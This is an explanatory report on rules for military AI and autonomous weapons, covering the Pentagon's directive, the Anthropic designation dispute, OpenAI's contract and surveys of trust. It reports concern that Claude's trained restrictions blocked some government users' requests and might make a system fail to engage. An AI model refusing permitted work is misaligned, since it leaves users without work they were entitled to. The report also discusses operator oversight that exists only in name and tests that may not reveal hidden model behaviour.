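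Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that these three mainly resisted making a future instrument binding. The experts' consensus on its elements may therefore mean less than it seems to, since governments can more easily accept strict wording that might end up optional. Meanwhile, operators will get their rules mostly from their own governments.

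### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main such rule in the United States is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the defence department revised it in January 2023. Its definition of autonomous weapons is nearly the same as the ICRC's, and it distinguishes them from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected.

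Autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment, on top of the usual testing, unless they meet specific exemptions, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The exemptions include supervised defences of ships and bases against sudden attack, so the naval guns can be exempt from the extra review. The policy also requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. One such failure is an "unintended engagement", which the 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists describes as damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

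Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive calls on commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. It also includes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which sets no fixed level. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the directive calls for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of AI but does not discuss how they are to get it.

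The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," said Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, according to Breaking Defense (2023). An autonomous weapon that targets individual people, which the ICRC would outlaw, could in principle pass the Pentagon's review if it complied with the law of war.

The directive may have changed since, or may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised version appears to be public as of early December. The directive lacks testing procedures specific to AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and an update could add them.

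The definition of an autonomous weapon is also in dispute. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to treat the whole AI "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. The choice matters for any rule based on conditions, because reviewers who examine only the drone may miss the software that picked its target.

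In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says a person now starts the action, but US forces may need "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be true because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future, when an operator's main task would be to notice an attack that should not happen.

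### A minimum in law

ARI thinks internal policy cannot withstand this pressure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and in a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon refused to accept the guardrails that the company wanted to keep. Congress has so far intervened only lightly. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, that section of the act covers notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and includes provisions on legal reviews.

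Some evidence suggests that softer guidance goes unheeded. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are separate from Directive 3000.09. But a condition such as continuous monitoring does little if the people building the system don't know whether it will happen.

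ARI proposes the five-second window described earlier as a minimum. Commanders who waived it would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for some cyber operations and covert actions. This would make full autonomy an exception that someone had to justify.

ARI derives the number from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people understand too little to act sensibly. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less. A driver has an easier job than an operator who must decide whether a shape on a screen is a civilian lorry, so the figure may well be too low for targeting.

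ARI's own reading of the Patriot accidents supports this point. It argues that when an operator has ten seconds or less, the difference between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless because the operator can't assess and override the machine in time. Five seconds is within that range, and an operator who spent exactly that long on each target could lawfully approve 720 an hour. ARI concedes that time is only a precondition, and that operators also need training, displays that show the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Another weakness is that the exemption for urgent defences would probably cover Patriot itself, the system in ARI's most detailed examples of failed supervision.

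Even so, a number has one advantage over "appropriate" judgment. An investigator can check a log to see whether the operator had five seconds.

### Meaningful human control and the dog handler

Many proposed conditions rely on meaningful human control, but that control can exist in name only. ARI cites a study of air-defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who call operators' control of these systems "meaning-less". Over decades, automation has made it normal for operators to approve what the machine proposes. Such systems would still comply with a rule that merely required a person at the controls.

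Wood questions a different part of the requirement, that people must understand the system. He expects advanced AI to remain opaque, and he doesn't think software that explains its own outputs will solve the problem, because operators would have to trust the explanations too, and a wrong explanation may damage their trust more than no explanation would. People are also opaque, he argues, yet soldiers trust one another. If he is right, a general rule that operators must see how a system reaches its outputs would exclude some systems they could use responsibly. He also thinks the operator's job is often better described as managing a system and deciding when to deploy it than as controlling it directly in real time.

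Wood's disagreement with the ICRC is narrower than it first appears. He assumes that soldiers must be able to predict a weapon well enough to control its effects, and he considers it impermissible to use one that is egregiously unpredictable. The ICRC's ban also concerns effects, so it doesn't obviously require understanding how a neural network works. They still disagree about whether someone must be able to explain the effects, or whether long experience of when the system goes wrong is enough.

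To gain that experience, Wood proposes that operators act as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler can't say what happens in her dog's brain, but she has learned when it is likely to misbehave. Her trust also depends on the role the dog was trained for. Two Labradors will both fetch on command, but one trained to hunt will bolt over any obstacle, while one trained as a guide dog will first keep its owner out of danger.

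Trust in a machine depends on its role in the same way. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people judge trustworthiness by whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system could reliably find and hit enemy vehicles while taking no account of nearby civilians. A unit at war with another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not.

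Handlers would have more to do than operators under any of the other proposals. They would start working with the system during its training, learn what data it used and what mistakes it made, and try to trick it into failing. In the field, they would have to halt any strike that put civilians at too much risk, and they would be accountable for what the system did. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. An army that buys a finished system from a contractor could not easily involve handlers in the initial training.

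Wood recognises that the analogy has limits. Networked AI can repeat one error across many weapons, whereas a dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests, as one remedy, that handlers keep working with the same software but treat the vehicle that carries it as expendable.

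Software updates may be a harder problem. A handler's feel for her dog stays useful because it is the same dog next month. But a developer can replace a model overnight, and the new version may fail where the old one worked. Wood presents his approach as a sketch and acknowledges that only research on real teams can show how explanations affect a handler's judgment. Familiarity might make her a better judge of the system or, as Annett and Giordano fear, make her complacent. An army could test this by asking handlers to predict a system's errors before and after an update, and comparing their predictions with those of operators who had only read the manual.

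## The case for leaving the choice of functions to commanders

Fixed limits on autonomy have to be written before anyone knows what the next battle will look like. Opponents of such limits accept the law of war, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but they oppose adding a general rule about which functions a machine may perform. They would let commanders decide for each mission and hold them responsible for the result. A commander might let software select targets in open ocean, far from any fishing boat, but not let the same software do so in a harbour. Diplomats writing a rule years earlier would have to foresee that difference, or their rule would treat both cases alike.

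The US Defense Department comes closest to this position, although it still requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

### When the link to the pilot fails

The most concrete argument for more autonomy comes from Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the noise grows stronger relative to the pilot's commands as the drone approaches. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the noise reaching the drone is 100 times as strong as the commands. When the jammer is 100 metres away, the noise is 10,000 times as strong. The link therefore tends to fail in the last moments of an attack, when steering matters most.

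The Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone operating in Ukraine, can complete an attack alone after a person selects the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. It does not need a radio link for that last stage. Drones of this kind often carry a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer, which can keep the chosen vehicle in view and correct the flight path after the link is lost.

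This justifies only limited autonomy, because the pilot has already chosen the target and the machine takes over only the steering and the strike. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. However, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. That matters little if the link fails five seconds before impact, but if it fails five minutes before, the tank could drive into a village, or the drone could lose sight of it and lock on to a bus.

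Commanders who wanted drones to hunt deep inside a jammed area, where no pilot could see a target, would need software that also selected targets. The technology is not yet ready. Transformer notes that current drones have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled people. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) likewise found that drones still need significant involvement from pilots.

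A general rule could account for jamming without leaving the whole choice to commanders. When a drone loses its link, the rule could let it finish an attack on a target that a person had picked seconds earlier, and otherwise require it to abort. An army would lose some drones and miss some targets under this rule. The rule could be looser for a driverless supply truck, since a truck that keeps driving after losing its link is much less likely to kill anyone.

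### Too little time, and lives at risk

Some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond, even with a perfect link. If a missile flying at 900 metres per second appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 28 seconds to respond. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has seven seconds for each. If ten arrive, it has less than three seconds for each, which is too little time to act sensibly, according to research that ARI cites.

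This is a good reason to reject a rule that limits autonomy to support work, but a weaker objection to conditions like ARI's and the Pentagon's, which exempt urgent defences.

Recent experience gives little support to the broader argument that whichever side selects targets faster will win. Steckler writes that AI tools for processing data greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success. Those tools mostly assisted people, so the strikes also show how much a military can speed up while keeping people involved.

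Autonomy might also save lives. An uncrewed truck puts no driver at risk. Remote control offers the same protection as long as the link works, because the driver is out of the vehicle whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. Supporters argue that autonomy could also protect civilians, because a machine never fires out of fear and, with only equipment at risk, can wait for clearer evidence about a target. If soldiers wrongly killed five civilians in every 100 strikes and a machine killed two, banning the machine would mean three more civilian deaths per 100 strikes.

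No such record exists yet. Transformer compares weapons with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed millions of miles of driving data and years of supervised testing, and even then worked only in carefully mapped places. Autonomous weapons have had no comparable preparation. Steckler adds that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could endanger soldiers and make conflict more likely. A government that expects few casualties of its own may be more willing to start a war.

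### The "any lawful use" policy

In a memorandum on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave procurement officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

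Hegseth's main reason for haste is competition. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute, including Directive 3000.09, though the memo does not mention the directive.

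The memo's seven leading projects include AI agents for office work and for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth pushes for speed in both without considering where a few hours' delay would matter.

An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's limits. It does not require anyone to delegate a function, and the law and the department's own rules still apply. But other parts of the memo reduce commanders' freedom to refuse to delegate. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed, and usage figures will be a factor in which systems are kept. A commander who concluded from trials that people should keep a certain task would be working against these incentives, even though the case for leaving the choice to commanders rests on their judgment.

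### What Anthropic refused

Hegseth's policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company would not allow Claude to be the basis of lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

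Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He did not object to such weapons on principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital. By his account, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and the Pentagon did not accept. This puts the company near the gradual view described earlier.

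His objection to surveillance was different, because better models would make the problem worse. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The government could therefore keep a promise to stay within the law and still carry out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Few commanders would accept that during an operation. However, the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond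 the usage limits.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case in general terms. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

This is a strong argument against a company's veto but not against statutory limits, because Congress also answers to the public. Accountability also does not give a commander all the knowledge she needs. She knows the terrain, the enemy and her orders better than any supplier does, but the developer knows more about how its model fails. Amodei made this point in a January email, writing that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Without that information, a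 commander would be partly guessing when she chose which functions to automate.

### The designation and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and Hegseth announced the designation. He formalised it on 3 March under two separate statutes. The next morning Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and commented, "I think we are very close here".

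Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that the first statute, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", did not fit Anthropic's conduct. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military was running it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

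The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation on 25 September. They accepted that the department had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had blocked some government users' requests. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but it does not cover the rest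 of the government.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks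 the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

Much of the dispute is about reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack when it should not, while the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The two courts described the risk of failing to engage differently. The California court said that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see the military's prompts or shut the model down. The best-known refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked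 with the agency to fix them. The appeals court considered restrictions that Anthropic might train into a later version.

The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, so the disagreement is about whether tests would reveal a hidden restriction. Government lawyers argued in July that the department cannot evaluate models as it would hardware, because the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the problem also applies to other companies' models. Tests that cannot find a hidden restriction may also miss a tendency to mistake buses for tanks, and commanders would have a poor basis for trusting any such model to select targets.

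### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The list includes both of Anthropic's limits.

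The contract itself is weaker on weapons. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so the clause still allows the AI to direct weapons that no rule requires a person to control. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policies. OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in the rules in force at signing, but Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it probably does not. On 2 March, the parties added firmer language on surveillance that explicitly covers commercially bought data.

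OpenAI relies on a technical limit, as well as on wording, to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. The models run only in data centres, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The jamming in Ukraine supports this argument, since a drone that depended on a data centre would fail when it lost its link. But Transformer describes drones whose onboard model makes split-second judgments while everything else happens in the cloud. In such a system, a large model could choose the targets before the link failed and leave only the final approach to the drone.

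OpenAI also runs its own safety software, which it can update, and places cleared staff alongside government users. That seems to give it more technical ways to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had. The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto therefore cannot be to technical control alone. But the extra control may have little practical effect. A source cited by Transformer said that OpenAI's filters could not detect whether a person had reviewed a strike, and could not block anything the government considered legal.

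OpenAI repeated its three limits in July and says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other companies may have asked for less. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the company's concerns. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the Pentagon's plan to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks.

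### What competition does and does not require

A government might refuse limits it would otherwise like because it is competing with other states. Transformer calls the arms race in autonomous weapons a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building the weapons, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built them than if both did. Invented scores for one state illustrate this, with higher scores meaning better outcomes for that state.

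| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State builds** | 4 | 1 |

The state scores one point more by building, whether or not its rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and score 1 each, when each could have scored 3 if neither had built.

These scores must differ across military functions. A navy that insists on human approval before responding to a salvo of missiles may lose its ships. A headquarters planning tomorrow's strike on a warehouse loses very little by having an officer spend an hour checking the target. Automating logistics may save money and staff, but an army will rarely lose a battle because a person approves its large orders. Competition therefore requires delegation only where human involvement would do a force more harm in combat than the machine's mistakes would. Missile defence usually passes that test,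 and finishing an attack after jamming may pass it too.

The table also shows why a state does worse under a limit that binds only itself than under one that binds both sides. A state that holds back alone may score 0, but each state scores 3 if both obey a mutual limit. A mutual limit still needs verification. Suppose a state that cheats scores 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if inspectors catch it early and its rival starts building too. If they catch it with probability *p*, its expected score is 4 − 3*p*. With these scores, cheating is worse than complying if inspectors catch more than a third of violations.

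Limits on autonomous functions may be hard to verify. Transformer notes that only a software choice keeps people involved in some current weapons. An inspector could examine such a drone and still not know what a later update would allow it to do. States could more easily verify limits on things they can see, such as the number of launchers or where forces deploy them. This difficulty gives governments a fair reason to doubt a treaty, but the United States weakens its complaint that rivals will not accept limits by opposing binding ones itself.

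Limits on function are also not the main obstacle to American drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, blames entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. Mass production would need non-Chinese components that do not yet exist, and armed forces would have to rework their doctrine, training and supply chains to use the drones well. He argues that a major war would remove many of these obstacles, but perhaps too late. He would keep meaningful human authority over force and modernise testing rather than gut it, partly because gutting it could discourage troops from adopting the weapons.

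His warning about timing is the best argument for preparing now, but most of that preparation does not depend on whether people or software select the targets. An army could spend years building factories, training crews and testing target-selection software while its pilots kept choosing what to attack.

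## Which functions officers and the public say they would trust to AI

Even a commander allowed to delegate any function to a machine needs officers willing to work with it, and a government needs voters who will tolerate the result. Most studies of these attitudes use questionnaires about hypothetical systems, so they record opinions rather than how people use real ones.

### An experiment at the US war colleges

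The most detailed evidence on officers comes from a survey that Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran in October 2023. He surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. They will help decide which AI systems the military adopts, but few are likely to operate one.

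Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, told these officers to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against an equally matched enemy. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology and, after each one, rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Each description covered nine attributes: the technology's platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the friendly troops it saved, its contribution to the mission, the rules governing it, and another country that used it.

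This is a conjoint experiment, in which a computer picks the level of every attribute at random. One description might combine full autonomy, high precision and intelligence collection in space, and the next might combine shared control, low precision and strikes from the ground.

Combining attributes at random lets a researcher isolate the effect of each one. Suppose an officer starts from a trust of .70 on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts .10 if the system carries out strikes, and subtracts .30 if it kills many civilians. If every strike system she reads about kills many civilians and no intelligence system does, she will rate strikes at .30 and intelligence at .70, and purpose will seem to make a difference of .40. If half the systems of each kind kill many civilians, her ratings will average .45 for strikes and .55 for intelligence, and the gap of .10 is the true effect of purpose.

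Lushenko reports marginal means and average marginal component effects. A marginal mean is the average rating of all descriptions that share a feature, whatever else they contain. An average marginal component effect is the change in the rating when one attribute moves from a baseline level to another, averaged over the other attributes. He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so .50 is neutral and a difference of .25 equals one step on the original five-point scale.

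The sample was small, with "nearly one hundred" high-quality responses that yielded more than 800 rated descriptions, according to Lushenko's earlier account for West Point's Modern War Institute. He called it a convenience sample that did not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. Nine ratings from one officer provide less information than nine from different officers, although his analysis allows for this.

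### What moved the officers

| Change in the description | Change in trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +.07 |
| Purpose: from strikes to protection | +.05 |
| Autonomy: from shared control to full autonomy | −.09 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +.11 |
| Rules: from none to international regulation | +.09 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +.05 |
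| Civilian casualties: from 0–2 to the highest level | −.31 |

Average trust was .68 for intelligence collection and .66 for protection, which implies about .61 for strikes, still on the trusting side of neutral. The gap between strikes and protection is weak evidence on its own because it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance.

A system's level of autonomy mattered slightly more to officers' trust than its purpose. Trust averaged .68 when a person and the machine shared control and .59 when the machine was fully autonomous. But Lushenko found less trust in manually operated systems than in shared control, so trust did not simply rise as automation fell. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", then conceded that AI was a big part of the future.

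The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by .12. If that is the drop in trust from removing the person from a strike system, the drop for the other three purposes must average about .08, since the average across all four was .09. On this reading, the officers disliked full autonomy in intelligence, communications and protection nearly as much as in strikes, which would count against the expectation that soldiers welcome autonomy as long as the machine does not shoot.

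The highest level of civilian casualties lowered trust by far the most, to an average of .47. Officers trusted a system less once it killed more than about 20 civilians, whatever it contributed to the mission. One respondent would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

The officers' trust did not depend on the platform or on which other country used the technology, even when that country was China or Russia. Competition is Hegseth's main reason for adopting AI quickly, but it did not increase these officers' trust in the technology. Regulation did increase their trust, which was almost the same for systems under US rules (.66) as for those under international rules (.67).

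We can't tell from the table which attribute matters most, because the size of each effect depends on the range of values Lushenko chose. Casualty levels run from almost none to mass casualties, and one officer's comment mentions 1,000 to 2,000. Purpose varies only among a few military tasks. A narrower range of casualties would have produced a smaller effect.

Random combination also creates some odd systems, such as a communications relay that kills hundreds of civilians. Lushenko accepts this as a fair picture of the uncertainty in war, but it changes the meaning of the .07 for purpose. That figure measures how much the officers cared about the job itself once they knew how many people the system had killed. Outside an experiment, an officer who hears that a machine carries out strikes will assume it may kill civilians, so the gap between strikes and intelligence is probably wider.

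Lushenko discusses AI used for strikes, intelligence collection, communication relay and protection. He mentions logistics only at the end, when he recommends more testing of software that supports it. Of the four purposes, relaying communications is the closest to support work. Under shared control, officers trusted a relay .11 more than a strike system, and their trust in intelligence collection exceeded their trust in a strike system by about the same amount.

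The officers in Lushenko's experiment read about a technology that the Army was already using in a war, and the scenario didn't mention advice to leaders. Yet in his article he presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force. He had earlier described the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield, which fits the wording better. He argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, since senior officers must connect all of them, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios.

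### Cadets, staff officers and troops under fire

American cadets were more willing than their future commanders to trust AI. In November 2023, Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. He reported for the Modern War Institute that they were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Armies therefore may not be able to rely on junior officers to reject error-prone systems.

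Australian trainees were warier of armed machines. In 2019, Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*, 800 of them considered deploying in a team that used robots "to achieve a combat mission", and most were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to do so when the robot had the most freedom to think and act by itself. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, argue that these views are especially important because the trainees will be the first generation to deploy autonomous systems systematically.

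The scenarios varied the robot's independence, but every mission involved combat, so the result shows discomfort with autonomy in combat. It is little evidence of whether the same trainees would have objected to a driverless fuel truck. It also predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and the chatbots that have since made AI familiar. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt examined how trainees' views of the risks and benefits of these weapons affected their willingness to deploy with them.

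In a separate article on design, Galliott and Wyatt concluded that difficulty of use would be a smaller barrier to trust than unreliable or opaque decisions and poor means of monitoring the machine. They asked about aids including a way to find out who had authorised a robot's actions, a description of its planned actions, and a measure of confidence in its decisions. An army could add all three without changing the functions the robot performs. If such aids raise trust, some of the apparent reluctance to delegate a function comes from being unable to check the machine.

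For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers taking Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, most with ten to fifteen years of service. The officers responded to a statement that armed forces should limit AI to "routine data collection and monitoring tasks". Many objected that this would deliberately weaken their own forces, and that limits should depend on how reliable, secure and usable each system was. By autumn 2025, most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that restraint would give the adversary the advantage.

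Asked whether advanced AI could run a precisely limited operation and give orders to soldiers, many officers said a person must keep the final say over lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to machines but not to people. Others thought "limited" was too vague to be useful. The officers would trust an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if they knew the system and testing had shown it to be reliable.

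The wording of this survey probably encouraged acceptance, because the officers had to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO members had approved a similar one. The statement about routine tasks also concerned the use of AI in general, so an officer could reject the limit and still want a person to approve everything the software did. Even so, the Finnish officers, whose country shares a long border with Russia, gave their adversary's use of AI as a main reason for accepting it, while trust among officers at the American war colleges did not change with the adversary's choices.

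Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider came closest to sampling operators when they studied troops who direct air support. According to Lushenko, they found that these troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the finding. The drones had human pilots, so the preference was not about machine autonomy, but it shows that trust can change with the level of danger even when the function stays the same.

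### Six uses of AI in nine countries

Surveys of the public are much larger. In early 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Appropriateness differs from trust, since someone might expect a weapon to work perfectly and still think it wrong to use.

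Three of the six uses were lethal. Within both the lethal and non-lethal groups, the researchers intended the machine's role to grow from advice to independent action. The table gives the mean ratings for four countries and the simple average of all nine.

| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
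| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identify potential targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

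Respondents in every country rated autonomous lethal force lowest, but its rating was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) In Taiwan its rating was 5.06, higher than the British rating for recommending evacuation routes.

People gave the first five uses similar average ratings. They rated finding targets for air strikes only 0.22 points below finding supply routes, and almost the same as jamming communications. Destroying the enemy without human intervention rated 0.41 points below suggesting attacks. The public seems to make little distinction between lethal and non-lethal work as long as a person remains involved. This suggests that software such as Lavender, which recommends targets, would meet much less public resistance than an autonomous weapon, although its errors can also kill.

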